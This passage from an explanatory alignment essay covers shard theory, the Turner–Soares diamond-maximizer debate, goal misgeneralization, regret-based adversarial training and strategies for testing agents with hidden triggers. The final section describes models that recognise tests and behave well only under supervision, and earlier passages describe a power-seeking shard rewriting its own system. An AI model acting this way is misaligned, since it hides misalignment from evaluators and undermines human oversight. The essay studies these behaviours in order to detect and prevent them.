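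By the end, the system has a strong diamond shard and weaker ones for things like power, reward, games and human approval. Once it understands how training changes its values, it protects its interest in diamonds, because losing it would mean fewer diamonds. Its shards then settle into a stable compromise. Before that, seeing a nearby diamond might have made it pass up 100 distant ones. Under the compromise, it fetches the distant diamonds first and looks at the nearby one afterwards, which satisfies both shards.

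Turner admits that many steps could fail. The diamond shard might not form, or it might stop working when the system realises that it is spread over a server farm rather than housed in a single robot. The shards could also be misaligned with one another. If the diamond shard dominates in training but situations after release activate the power-seeking shard more strongly, the power-seeking shard might lead the system to rewrite itself in ways that strengthen that shard. The selective agent would be an early version of this problem, since its proxy controls its behaviour only in rare contexts.

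In his reply, *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that training a system around diamonds produces an unintelligent robot. Making it intelligent requires tasks that reward thinking, and these also promote goals such as understanding the world and using memory efficiently. Any interest in diamonds would probably come with an interest in glittering things, cut stones or being close to diamonds.

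Soares's main objection concerns what happens once the system starts to resolve its inner conflicts. Many people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one but could drop a nuclear bomb that would kill as many. Someone who notices this might decide to care about distant people as much as those nearby, or to care less about both. Soares argues that the outcome depends on details of how a mind reflects, and that the strongest value needn't prevail. In *niceness is unnatural*, he argues much the same about kindness. Human kindness grew out of particular features of our ancestors' surroundings and our brains, so a mind with a different history would probably end up with something else, and reflection would probably destroy any kindness it did have.

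Turner accepts that the system would also acquire other values, but asks why they should replace the interest in diamonds rather than coexist with it. A system that decides mostly by counting diamonds would reject any plan to adopt values that would lead it to make none. He expects shards to remove one another mainly when they directly conflict. Otherwise they can trade, for instance by using one comet for diamonds and another for staples.

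One commenter thought the shards most closely tied to planning and reflection, such as curiosity and power-seeking, would have an unfair advantage. We may plan around our own urge to eat ice cream, and such a system might come to plan around its safer habits. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more context and rewarding the system when its reflection favours diamonds. It is unclear how much an interest in diamonds learned in mazes would influence reflection without such training.

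The evidence from humans points both ways. A defender of Turner's side asked whether humans stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful. A critic replied that more educated and richer people tend to have fewer, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. The defender answered that almost nobody in rich countries gives up having children for the sake of education. The birth rates make it hard to believe that reflection leaves old values unchanged, but they don't support the claim that it destroys them.

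The experiments on two-stage training in mazes support Turner's advice to instil the intended value early, since early preferences persisted. But those agents couldn't reflect on or rewrite their values, and Soares expects the plan to fail when agents do.

Even if Turner is right about diamonds, the result may not carry over to the values we care about most. Shards can compromise on diamonds by splitting the available matter, because half of it still makes a great many diamonds. A value such as not deceiving people is harder to divide, and an agent that respects it only half the time is still unsafe. Turner's hypothetical system kills everyone because no strong value in its bundle opposes doing so. A bundle of values is safer than a single wrong goal only if some of the values restrain the others when it matters.

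### Goals that training cannot separate

Turner's trainers replace the diamond with other objects, which separates two goals that would otherwise earn the same reward. Without this step, the training environment has what *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that the same policies are optimal for both goals in every situation used for training. The original corridor has this ambiguity, so further training there could not separate "reach the coin" from "reach the right end".

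The paper then assumes that the goals diverge badly in some new situation, so that every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very poorly by the right one. It also assumes that the training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in the new situation. The result doesn't give a probability for this. A training method could still tend to produce the right agent, but because of its inductive biases rather than its rewards.

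Ambiguity also arises when people judge an agent's answers. Suppose developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer. The goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" produce the same answers as long as the engineer makes no mistakes, but different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The problem is worse if the engineer's training labels contain mistakes that follow a pattern the model can learn. The paper proves that every agent that performs optimally under those labels will then predict the engineer's judgement instead of reporting its own.

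The paper's definition of goal misgeneralization requires an agent to pursue the wrong goal with full capability in the new situations. Neither Policy B, which turns back for a coin only within three cells, nor the clumsy agent meets this standard. Ambiguity in training still affects both, because if pursuing the proxy never reduces reward, training can't remove even a partial attraction to it.

### Training on the situations that separate them

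The obvious remedy is to add distinguishing levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' term for situations in which the goals require different actions. A few such levels may not be enough. If the coin is on the left in 1 per cent of training corridors, policy A still earns 0.99 on average, while the best possible average is 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best can therefore end with policy A.

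Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, which is how much less an agent earns on a level than the best possible policy would. For a policy π and a level m,

$$G(\pi, m) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', m) - V(\pi, m)$$

where V is the average reward. An adversary, which is a second program, looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Policy A has a regret of 0 when the coin is on the right and 1 when it is on the left, so the adversary would soon show it nothing but coins on the left. Against policy B, it would choose the seven positions more than three cells to the left. Regret is high wherever an agent's behaviour costs it reward, so the method doesn't depend on whether the agent has a wrong goal or only a rule that fails in some places.

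An adversary that looked only for low rewards would be less useful. It could choose mazes in which walls completely surround the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Regret in such a maze is 0, because no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level.

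The experiments used three grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys-and-chests. With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents pursued the proxy until levels that distinguished it from the goal made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had been enough. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when such levels made up only 1 per cent of the underlying levels, and some methods worked with fewer.

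The methods had trouble when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because the adversary can't repeat a level it has never found. A version that edited existing levels could prevent the failure even if it started with no distinguishing levels, but only if its edits could create them. Regret is also difficult to estimate. Outside simple games, nobody knows the best possible reward, so the adversary used the highest reward the agent had earned on a level. In the key game this estimate was misleading, since agents rarely earned a high reward by chance, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

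Regret-based training also needs correct rewards in the unusual situations it seeks out. For the model that checks code, the adversary would look for bugs, but the engineer still couldn't see the subtlest ones. The method therefore helps when situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal are rare in training, but much less when the people giving the rewards can't tell the two apart.

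### Choosing what to test

Random tests often miss the selective agent, but testers who know something about its trigger can do much better. If they make the triggering context appear in 10 per cent of tests instead of 1 per cent, each test has a 9 per cent chance of exposing the agent, and the chance that 100 tests all miss it falls from 40 per cent to about 1 in 12,000.

Shard theory suggests looking for triggers in an agent's training history. Testers could vary features that accompanied reward, such as places, objects, instructions and prompt styles, and check unusual combinations. For simple maze agents, Brown and Young's method can already predict from training history which objects will attract an agent, so testers could start with those objects. For language models, the work on conditional misalignment suggests testing with cues that resemble the training data, even when a model passes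 standard tests without them.

People who expect coherent goals would choose different tests. They would offer the agent a chance to give up reward on its present task for something large and lasting, and see whether it makes the same choice in unrelated settings. If the idea that power is useful for most goals predicts an agent's behavior best when great power is within reach, testers have to simulate the most informative tests because nobody can run them for real.

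Simulations work only if the agent can't recognise them. Ngo and colleagues expect a misaligned policy to behave well while it predicts that supervisors would penalise anything else. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the selective agent's trigger is the absence of a test, 10,000 tests are no better than 100. Developers would then have to monitor the agent after release, or find and disable whatever its network uses to recognise tests, as experimenters hid the cheese from the maze network by editing its activations.
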